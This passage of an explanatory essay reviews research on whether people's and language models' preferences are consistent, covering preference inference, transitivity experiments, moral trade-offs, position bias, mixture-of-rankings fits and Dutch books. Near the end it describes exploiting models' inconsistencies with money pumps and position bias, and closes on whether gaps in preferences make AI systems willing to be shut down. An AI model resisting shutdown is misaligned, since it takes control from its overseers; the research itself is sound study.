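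After Hausman responded to the criticism, Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Another reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification without assuming that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside Joe. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to how the person reasons. But many consistent sets of preferences may fit Joe's attitudes equally well, just as several rankings could tie under Kemeny's rule, and we would still have to choose one.

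### Telling wants from errors

Perhaps we could find out what Joe wants by watching him for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't. They split an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Here are five such explanations of Joe's choices between cake and fruit:

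| What Joe wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake, slightly more than fruit | Takes the front item unless he wants the other much more |
| Fruit, slightly more than cake | Takes the front item unless he wants the other much more |
| Whichever item is at the front | Takes what he wants most |
| Whichever item is at the back | Takes what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Always takes the front item |

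All five predict exactly the same behaviour. On the first, Joe makes a mistake when he takes fruit, and on the second, when he takes cake. More observations of these choices won't help us decide between the five. In general, for any behaviour and any wants, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from those wants, so the problem remains even if we already know what someone would do in every possible situation.

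Simplicity does not single out the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner. Every explanation determines all of the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanations in the last three rows add only a few instructions to that description, so they are among the simplest, and we can construct their counterparts for any person. The third row is Shah's trick of rewarding an agent for doing whatever it does.

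We can also reverse both parts of any explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and acts on those wants in the opposite way. The reversed explanation predicts the same behavior, and its program is barely longer, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal from someone who tries to avoid it and fails every time.

These results assume a programming language in which a few basic steps, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation is more complex than these strange ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain details such as why irrelevant numbers have a larger effect on what people will pay for chocolate than on what they will pay for wine.

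Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A common one in AI research is that people make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption fails when errors are systematic. For example, if the cafeteria put cake at the front four days out of five, it would lead us to conclude that Joe likes cake.

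### Building a utility function from partial preferences

In his own 2019 research agenda, the subject of the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong assumes that people's preferences can be found in their mental models. A partial preference compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Two people who behave identically could have different partial preferences, so the impossibility result doesn't rule out finding them.

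An AI would find these comparisons by asking short hypothetical questions, chosen to avoid creating new preferences, and would record how strong each preference is. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be less biased, and these would raise or lower the strength of the others. The AI would then combine all of these preferences into one utility function.

Armstrong first planned to give each comparison its own utility function and add them up. But if someone prefers A to B and B to C, also recording that they prefer A to C would double the gap between A and C, even though that preference already follows from the other two. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* therefore switches to a version of least squares. If all three comparisons have a strength of 1, the first two imply a gap of 2 between A and C, the third implies a gap of 1, and the method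 gives a gap of 4/3.

*Full toy model for preference learning* tries this on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move along a conveyor belt and out of the room, but it has never compared having an egg on the belt with having one anywhere else. The method fills this gap by giving both groups the same average utility. As a result, an egg near the start of the belt has positive utility, although nothing in the robot's preferences suggests that this is good. The problem disappears only because the robot also has a preference that only the bins should matter.

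Real people would have far larger gaps. One reader of the agenda valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to extend this to arbitrary physical systems, since nobody knows how to tell which of them are conscious. Another pointed out that once we have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong accepts much of this and describes the utility function as something we construct rather than discover. He wants one mainly because he expects it to remain stable if an agent modifies itself. He hopes that the many arbitrary choices in the procedure won't matter much, as long as each version avoids disasters.

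## Experiments on the consistency of people's choices and moral judgments

Every method for repairing preferences starts from a record of what the agent prefers. That record is hard to make for real people, because they may choose differently when offered the same two options twice. An experimenter who finds a cycle in someone's answers has to work out whether the person's preferences are cyclic or whether some of the answers came from mistakes or passing moods.

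### Telling a cycle from noise

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who meets his supervisor three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. Every choice therefore follows a ranking by distance, but the percentages form a cycle because that ranking changes from day to day.

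Researchers mostly use two models of this kind of variation:

- *One ranking with errors.* The person has a single ranking and picks the higher option in each pair at least half the time.
- *A mixture of rankings.* Each choice follows some ranking perfectly, but the ranking can change from one choice to the next.

The supervisor's choices fit the mixture model but not the model with one ranking. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a colleague picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. In a mixture, B ranks above A, and C above B, at most 10% of the time each, so A must rank above C at least 80% of the time. If the colleague picks A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture fits, but one ranking with errors does.

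| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Fits one ranking with errors? | Fits a mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 67% | 67% | 33% | No | Yes |
| Colleague | 90% | 90% | 70% | Yes | No |
| Someone with a steady cycle | 100% | 100% | 0% | No | No |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |

Both models fit someone who tosses a coin every time, so a good fit doesn't mean that a person has firm preferences.

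### Tversky's gambles

The best-known attempt to produce real cycles is by Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

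Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances looked similar, and the gamble more likely to win when the chances clearly differed. Someone who chooses this way prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a. This resembles the rule about taking the higher academic rank unless the difference in pay is large.

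Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles, rather than how common they are. He tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks, and by the end each had chosen between every pair 20 times. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and for five of them Tversky's statistical test rejected the explanation that they had a single ranking and sometimes made errors. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%.

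The pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, six when Tversky doubled the steps between the chances of winning, and eight when he cut the steps between the prizes to ten cents.

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's test. After they corrected it, only one student's violation was statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce such a large one less than 5% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues then tried the mixture model on the same data. No ranking can agree with all five preferences in the cycle from a to e and back, so under a mixture the five percentages can add up to at most 400%. For the student described above, they add up to 410%, while a perfectly steady cycle would give 500%. When all such limits are tested together, chance would produce a deviation like this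 student's about a third of the time. Two of the eight students' choices fitted the mixture model perfectly, and only one student's differed from it significantly.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They converted the prizes to 2007 dollars and added two more sets of gambles, one with equal average winnings and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in every set. Only two of the 54 resulting tests of the mixture model showed a significant violation, and chance alone could easily produce more than that.

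However, both violations came from the same student, and each had a probability below 1%. If the two results were independent, the chance of finding such a student among 18 would be less than one in 500. This student probably did not follow a mixture of rankings. But that doesn't show that the student's preferences were cyclic, because someone like the supervisor's colleague, who has one ranking but makes errors, can also violate the mixture model.

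Regenwetter and colleagues checked their test's sensitivity by simulating people whose choice percentages no mixture could produce, and the test detected 77% of them. It also found significant violations in four of twelve birds from an earlier study. The test can't detect people who choose by tossing a coin, so the experimenters included some pairs in which one gamble was much better, to discourage students from choosing that way.

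Another way to separate real cycles from noise is to repeat the same questions, since a real cycle should recur. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) estimated how often people made errors from how often they changed their answers to repeated questions. Few people repeated an intransitive pattern, and the data were compatible with everyone having transitive preferences.

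### Sharing money with a stranger

Experimenters can test moral choices in the same way as Ruth's purchases of fruit if they put a price on doing good. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. In one problem, students had 60 tokens, each worth 10 cents if kept and 20 cents if given away. Across the problems, giving someone a dollar cost between 25 cents and $4. Each student solved eight or eleven problems, knowing that the experimenters would pay out the money according to their choice in one of them.

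The choices of 158 of the 176 students satisfied GARP, the condition that rules out loops in the preferences a shopper's purchases reveal. Only three of the other 18 students scored below 0.95 on the cost efficiency index. The test was fairly demanding, because someone who divided the tokens at random would violate GARP 78% of the time with eight problems and 95% with eleven.

Some students passed because they followed a very simple rule. Forty kept everything, 25 always made the two payments equal, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more for them. But of the 100 students who followed none of these rules, 82 also had no violations, so their choices fit a utility function that depends on both people's earnings.

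Consistent students were not always generous. In one session, Andreoni and Miller let students lower the value of everyone's tokens, including their own, when the other person was due to receive more. They found that 23% had jealous preferences of this kind, which can be as consistent as any others.

### Soldiers and civilians

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied the same test to judgments about killing. They told 1,745 American adults about a country that is certain to win a war but can end it sooner by bombing enemy civilians, which saves soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, six million soldiers die if there is no bombing, and every million civilians killed saves two million soldiers. The instructions asked participants to choose zero, one, two or three million civilian deaths, according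 to what they felt was morally right. Each person judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, then judged them all again with a different background story.

Depending on the story, between 71% and 78% of participants never violated GARP. Random answers would typically produce 61 violations. Even simulated people, whose answers the researchers drew at random from real participants' answers to each scenario, typically had 45.

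About a fifth of participants gave the same extreme answer every time, such as never killing any civilians, so they couldn't violate GARP. An absolute ban on bombing civilians can be represented here by a utility function equal to the number of civilians spared. But 71% of participants compromised at least once, killing some civilians but not as many as would save the most lives. About six in ten of those who compromised still had no GARP violations in a given story.

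Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an unconscious mental system that weighs moral values against each other and picks the option with the most "rightness". The data support only the weaker claim that most people answered *as if* they were maximising a utility function. Someone who always killed half as many civilians as they could would, apart from rounding, maximise the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, so their choices would satisfy GARP even if they never weighed one value against another. Participants as a group were more responsive to the trade-off than this rule is, because they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

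The experiment was partly a test of Joshua Greene's theory that moral judgments come from two processes, emotion and reasoning. In one version of the theory, an emotional alarm against harming bystanders can't be weighed against other considerations. Greene replied that the theory doesn't rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that the theory still can't explain why people's compromises were so consistent with one another.

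The background story changed how much each group's lives counted. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a utility function to the average answers, with weights for the two groups that add up to 1:

| Background story | Weight on civilians | Weight on soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers were drafted | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 0.20 |
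| Civilians supported the war, soldiers were drafted | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Most participants (78%) changed some of their answers when the story changed, and about half of these participants had no violations in either story. To represent the answers of this half, we need a separate utility function for each story, unless we treat the death of a volunteer as a different outcome from the death of a conscript. This distinction seems sensible, as it did with Erna and the last apple, because most people think it matters whether someone agreed to take a risk.

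Both experiments tested a single trade-off in a single session, which took Guzmán and colleagues' participants about fifteen minutes. Neither can show whether the value someone puts on a stranger's earnings is consistent with the value they put on a stranger's life, or whether they would give the same answers a year later. Someone could pass every test of this kind and still have cyclic preferences among options from different tests.

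### Which wrong is worse?

Ruth's rules covered promises, favours and emergencies, so a test of them would have to compare several kinds of moral consideration. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a test in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*. They tested 28 people on seven principles from moral foundations theory, which psychologists use to classify moral values. The principles were authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's bodies, and care for their feelings. Participants compared short descriptions of acts that violated different principles.

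All 28 people's answers were consistent with both a single ranking with errors and a mixture of rankings. But the single-ranking model did poorly when the researchers allowed only low error rates, and a statistical comparison of the models favoured the mixture. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the test for language models, reports that most of the 28 people ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad.

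Everyone passed, but this is weak evidence of consistency because both models apply to choice percentages and allow coin tossing. By contrast, someone who answered each question once at random would almost certainly produce a cycle, because seven principles make 21 pairs and only 0.24% of the ways to answer all 21 form a ranking. The low-error model would rule out coin tossing, but it did poorly.

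Percentages can also hide cycles when they combine answers about different acts. Suppose that for one set of acts someone always judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disobedience, and disobedience worse than disloyalty, and for another set always judges the reverse. Each set gives a perfect cycle, but the combined percentages are all 50%, which fits a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues point out that averaging can make answers fit the mixture model when the separate sets don't, but can never make them violate it when every set fits. They mention the 2025 study as an example of research that combines answers this way. The study's results are good evidence that people's moral judgments have some order, but they don't show that each person applies one firm ranking of principles from case to case.

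### When people see their own inconsistencies

Someone who breaks an axiom may regard the choice as a mistake or decide that the axiom is wrong. In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants who differed in intelligence, emotional stability and social skills. He had again selected students who tended to ignore small differences in intelligence but not large ones, and their choices were intransitive in 31% of the sets of three applicants. When he interviewed the students, none had noticed this, and a few firmly denied that it was possible. One student, on seeing the record, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule that leads to such cycles, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

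This student thought transitivity was reasonable, and so was a rule that violates it, but could not keep both. Savage had faced a similar conflict over the Allais choices and resolved it by changing his choices. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same if they saw explicit arguments for the axiom that those choices violate. People continued to violate the axiom, and many researchers concluded that those who make the Allais choices really have those preferences.

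In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first gave participants a financial incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that conflicted with an axiom they had picked. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them, so their original choices were mistakes by their own standards.

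Perhaps the two experiments differ because people become attached to their first commitment. They may feel bound by a general principle they have just endorsed, or look for reasons to defend a gamble they have just picked. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that existing tests of whether violations are mistakes involve some "education" or "preaching". If that affects people's answers, their revised choices may partly reflect what the experimenter taught them rather than preferences they already had.

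## Measurements of consistency in language models

Language models are easier to test than people. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and if each question starts a new conversation, it can't remember its earlier answers and try to match them. Most researchers show a model many pairs of options and ask it to choose one from each.

### From choices to scores

A model may answer the same question differently when asked again, so researchers first work out how often it picks each option. They can repeat the question many times, or they can use the probabilities the model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the question asks for "1" or "2", the probabilities of those two tokens show how strongly the model favours each option.

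*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this formula is equivalent to adding random noise to a utility for each option and picking the highest total. But the scores depend on the whole question, so an option may get a different score when it comes second instead of first, or when it is compared with a different option. The model's choices can therefore still form cycles, so the equivalence does not mean that every language model has a utility function.

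The next step is to look for a single score per option that explains all the percentages. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the model should pick A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time.

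Fitted utility scores always rank the options, even when the model's choices are cyclic. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal, which wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. So researchers also count cycles in the choices, usually by checking three options at a time. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of these triples would be cyclic on average.

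### Does consistency rise with capability?

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

Critics have questioned how much these answers show. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that many of the outcomes were abstract or unrealistic, and that the models stated preferences without facing any consequences. Chawla and colleagues object that fitting one score per outcome treats every cycle as noise. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) ran stress tests and found that substantial incoherence remained, so Andrews considers the strength of the original finding contested.

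Wang and colleagues had 20 models perform the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, picked the one it preferred to answer, and then answered it. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. The researchers wrote the other 20 to prompt the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything, and nearly every model liked these best.

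More capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its share of cyclic triples was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51. The experiment compared questions only within 20 groups of ten, so it could not detect cycles that ran across groups.

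Some of this pattern comes from position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears. Wang and colleagues measured this bias on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings and on which a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. When models chose between work tasks from various occupations, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points. With a bias that large, it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks about 257 times for every time it picked the second.

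A bias this strong creates cycles even if the model has no cyclic preferences. The experiment put the options in random order, so if a model always took the first one, its choice in each pair would be random.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was 200 points or more. On the Quora questions, the correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60. But when they compared the models' ranks rather than their scores, the correlation was −0.43, which is not statistically significant with only 14 models left. On the work tasks, the correlation between capability and cycles fell to −0.25, which is also not significant.

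They prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever their cause. That makes sense if we want to know whether we can rely on a model's choices. But position bias makes it harder to tell whether more capable models have more consistent preferences among the tasks themselves. A weaker model might rank the tasks fairly consistently, but its habit of taking the first option would hide this.

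### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues tested seven language models with publicly available weights. The models compared jokes, characters in the path of a runaway car, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of radioactive isotopes, with 50 options in each task.

If one score per option and independent noise explained a model's choices, then whenever the model picked A over B and B over C each at least half the time, it would pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The supervisor's colleague in the last section breaks this rule by picking A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C only 70%, although these preferences don't form a cycle.

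Small violations can happen by chance, so Chawla and colleagues found the closest statistical model that uses one score per option, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and measured how badly those sets broke the rule. The real answers broke it by more in nearly every combination of language model and task.

This also held within each fixed wording and order, but the size of the effect varied widely. The average shortfall exceeded the simulated shortfall by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With enough answers, even a tiny departure from a single ranking is statistically significant.

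To explain the inconsistencies, Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several rankings. Before each answer, it draws one of up to five rankings, where ranking k has probability π_k. With probability α_k it then tosses a coin, and otherwise it follows that ranking's Bradley–Terry scores:

P(A over B) = the sum over k of π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × P_k(A over B)].

The method favors a small number of rankings. It reports an effective number of rankings that accounts for their weights, so two equally common rankings count as 2, and a 90–10 split between two rankings counts as about 1.4.

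| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.)

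Extra rankings can make a model look better simply by giving it more freedom to fit the data. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. In most cases the mixture of rankings did at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest on the runaway car and the half-lives.

The runaway-car task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to the human answers and found three rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The remaining 15% follows neither pattern. These answers came from many people, so the different rankings may belong to different people.

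Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which was similar to the most common human one. The older and smaller Gemma 3 12B matched neither of the main human rankings. Under one of its rankings, it spared pregnant women but sacrificed a child in a pushchair. Other pairs of models had similar overall rankings but differed in some of the component rankings, so comparing only the overall rankings would not have revealed the difference.

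The fitted mixtures alone can't show whether these extra rankings come from competing values or from confusion. Chawla and colleagues, who describe language models as a "parliament of thoughts", interpret them as competing values in moral tasks and as confusion in factual ones. In one factual task, DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ranking of 50 cities by population put Denver 41st, while two others put it third. Denver is actually the 19th largest city in the country. These rankings differ because of errors about Denver, not because the model has several definitions of population. Extra rankings in moral tasks could also come from confusion.

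Gemma 4 31B also doesn't fit the theory well. Its choices about the runaway car failed the test for a single ranking, but the fitted mixture contained only one, so something else must explain its inconsistencies. The noise may not be independent, for example because the scores of similar characters rise and fall together. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a mixture. Their method also became less accurate with five rankings when they tested it on artificial data, so we shouldn't rely much on the figures close to 5.

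### Which wrong is worse, according to five models

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of the seven principles from the human study in the last section. There were six sets of acts, from the most to the least severe, and each set appeared in two orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly and applied three tests:

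| Model | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | A mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

If the models had answered at random, we would expect none of the 60 sets to pass even the weakest test, so their answers have some structure.

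But the structure may have little to do with morality. If the pairs come from one list, with the earlier act always shown first, a model that always picks the first act will rank the acts in the order of the list and pass all three tests. Grok's results for the most severe acts look much like this. With the pairs shown in one order, it ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst of the seven, and an ambassador who jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans as the least bad. When the researchers swapped the two acts in every pair, it ranked the ambassador worst and the husband least bad. The two rankings differ on 20 of the 21 pairs. Both pass the weakest test, and the one that ranks the ambassador worst is Grok's only ranking that passes at 90%.

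Swapping the order of the acts changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 cases across all five models. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities, as many studies do. With these averages, four of the five models passed both the weakest test and the mixture test. One of the four was Gemini, which had failed the mixture test on all 12 of its individual sets. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people did. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that these models share stable and fairly human moral priorities.

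In the paper's results, these average rankings differ from the model's ranking of every individual set for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking of the fourth set of acts, in both orders, but the paper reports that no model's average ranking matches its ranking of any individual set.

An average ranking can also reflect a real but slight tendency. Suppose a model picks the first act 99% of the time when it is the worse one and 95% when it is the milder one. Over both orders, it picks the worse act (99% + 5%)/2 = 52% of the time. The average correctly shows that the model is slightly sensitive to how bad the acts are, but the order of the acts determines nearly every answer. In all six sets, people had rated the examples of physical harm as more serious than the examples of disloyalty, so the models may have responded to how serious each act was rather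 than which principle it violated.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chawla and colleagues reject single rankings and favour mixtures. Wasson and colleagues find that a single ranking fits more often than a mixture does. Their studies differ in several ways:

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven fairly small open-weight models | Five widely used models |
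| Options | 50 in each of four tasks | Seven principles, with different acts in each set |
| Answers | Repeated choices, after any reasoning | Probabilities of the first token, without reasoning |
| Test for one ranking | One score per option, with independent noise | The favoured act wins at least 50% or 90% of the time |
| Test for a mixture | Up to five rankings predict better than one | Some mixture matches the probabilities exactly |

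Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their different definitions of "one ranking". The supervisor's colleague passes Wasson and colleagues' weakest test but fails Chawla and colleagues' test. A model could therefore count as having one ranking in the first study but not in the second, even if it behaved the same way in both.

The two mixture tests differ even more. Wasson and colleagues test whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce a model's exact probabilities. These mixtures include every Bradley–Terry model, because adding independent noise to a set of scores and picking the highest is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random. They also include every mixture that Chawla and colleagues could fit. So if a model's probabilities fail this test, neither a single set of Bradley–Terry scores nor a mixture of the kind Chawla and colleagues fit can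 reproduce them exactly. Chawla and colleagues make the weaker claim that several rankings predict better than one. Both findings can be true of the same model, because a mixture can predict better than a single ranking without being exact.

The mixture test is also stricter for models than for people, because tests on models allow only for rounding, while tests on people have to allow for sampling error. To fit a mixture, the supervisor's colleague would have had to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model in the same position would fail if it picked A 79% of the time, although an experiment with 20 repetitions per pair could not detect so small a violation. All 28 people passed the mixture test and most of the models' sets failed it, but we can't conclude from this that people are more consistent than models.

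Averaging may also favour Chawla and colleagues' mixtures. They checked for inconsistency within each wording and order, but fitted the mixtures to answers pooled across all of them. If a model follows one ranking under one wording and another under a different wording, the pooled answers will look like a mixture, even though the wording determines which ranking it uses. This is still a kind of plurality, but it reflects sensitivity to wording rather than conflict between values. Fitting the mixtures separately for each wording and order would help to distinguish the two.

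### Does reasoning help?

Wasson and colleagues needed the probability of the first token, so they turned off reasoning and made the models answer immediately. They leave open whether a model that reasoned before answering would be more consistent.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four axioms of expected utility theory and found that those that reasoned before answering complied more often. Their tests worked as follows:

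- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped. A model failed if it could not decide or changed its answer.
- For transitivity, they compared three options in pairs. In one case, the options were to tell a lie that saves a life, to say nothing and let the person die, and to tell the truth with the same result.
- For continuity, they offered either $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch from the $20 to the gamble only once.
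- For independence, they checked whether a preference between two lotteries survived when they mixed both with the same third lottery.

In the last two tests, the models were told to maximise money. The gamble is then worth more than $20 whenever the chance of $30 is above 50%, so a model can calculate the correct answer. Better results on these tests show that reasoning helps a model pursue a goal it has been given, but not that the model has consistent goals of its own. The tests of completeness and transitivity come closer to measuring the consistency of a model's own goals, because they did not always specify a goal.

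Other results suggest that reasoning reduces position bias. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models that could reason had an average bias of 94 Elo points on the Quora questions, compared with 230 for those that could not. On the work tasks, the averages were 101 and 417. The two groups consisted of different models, however, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

A model that reasons before answering can still be inconsistent. Chawla and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1 14B reason first, and its choices about the runaway car were among the hardest to explain with a single ranking. Models can also be consistent without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster made twelve models choose between investments by producing a single token, and their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models only had to compare two numbers for each investment, its expected return and its risk, which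 is presumably much easier than deciding whether cruelty is worse than disloyalty.

Even these models were not fully consistent. Moving an investment to a different position could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse. These changes mostly affected the strength of the preference, so they changed the choice only when two investments were almost equally attractive.

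### Exploiting a model's inconsistencies

Another way to measure inconsistency is by how much money someone could make from it. In 2025 Chadwick and colleagues showed that cyclic preferences expose language models to money pumps, and incoherent probabilities to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. They also proposed ways to correct the models' answers afterwards.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting at the odds implied by 15 models' predictions of stock returns. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in a certain range, a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the range just above, and an 81.67% chance that it would fall in either. If a trader could buy and sell bets at these odds that pay $1 if they win, buying a bet on each range would cost 78.33 cents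 in total, and selling a bet on the combined range would bring in 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the trader would keep just over three cents.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS 120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in predictive accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. Adding irrelevant details to a question could raise the profit tenfold. These results concern beliefs, but expected utility requires both beliefs and preferences to be consistent. If a model's probabilities depend on irrelevant details, its choices under risk may depend on them too, even if it always values the outcomes the same way.

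A model that answers each offer in a new conversation is easy to exploit with a money pump. It can't follow a policy like Thornley's, which requires remembering the options it has turned down, unless somebody gives it a record of them. If it also has a strong position bias, a trader can exploit it without finding a cycle in its preferences, by putting the option that is more profitable for the trader in the position the model tends to choose.

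### Training models to be consistent

Andrews suggests using representation theorems to train models as well as to test them. A computer would generate choice problems, the model would answer them, and training would penalise the model more the further its answers were from fitting any utility function or set of probabilities. Nobody would have to supply correct answers, because the penalty would depend only on how consistent the model's answers were with one another.

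There are three versions of the penalty. For probabilities, it is the largest profit that a Dutch book could guarantee. For purchases, it is 1 minus the cost efficiency index, which is based on Afriat's theorem. For investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events, it checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money can explain all the choices. The problems can describe the same choice in several ways to make the model consistent across wordings.

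Andrews has not yet trained a model this way, but Buchanan and Foster showed that training can give a model a particular utility function. They trained an open-weight model to match each of several levels of risk aversion, and its choices came very close to the targets. They specified the preferences in advance, whereas Andrews's penalties would allow any consistent preferences.

That freedom lets a model avoid the penalty in unhelpful ways. A model that always spent half its budget on each of two goods would score perfectly on the test for purchases, whether the goods were apples and oranges or medicine and poison. The choice of axioms matters too. Andrews points out that the third version would penalise a model for preferring known risks to unknown ones, which some people would consider sensible caution. Training that penalised every inconsistent choice could also remove the gaps in preferences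 that Thornley hopes will make AI systems willing to be shut down.

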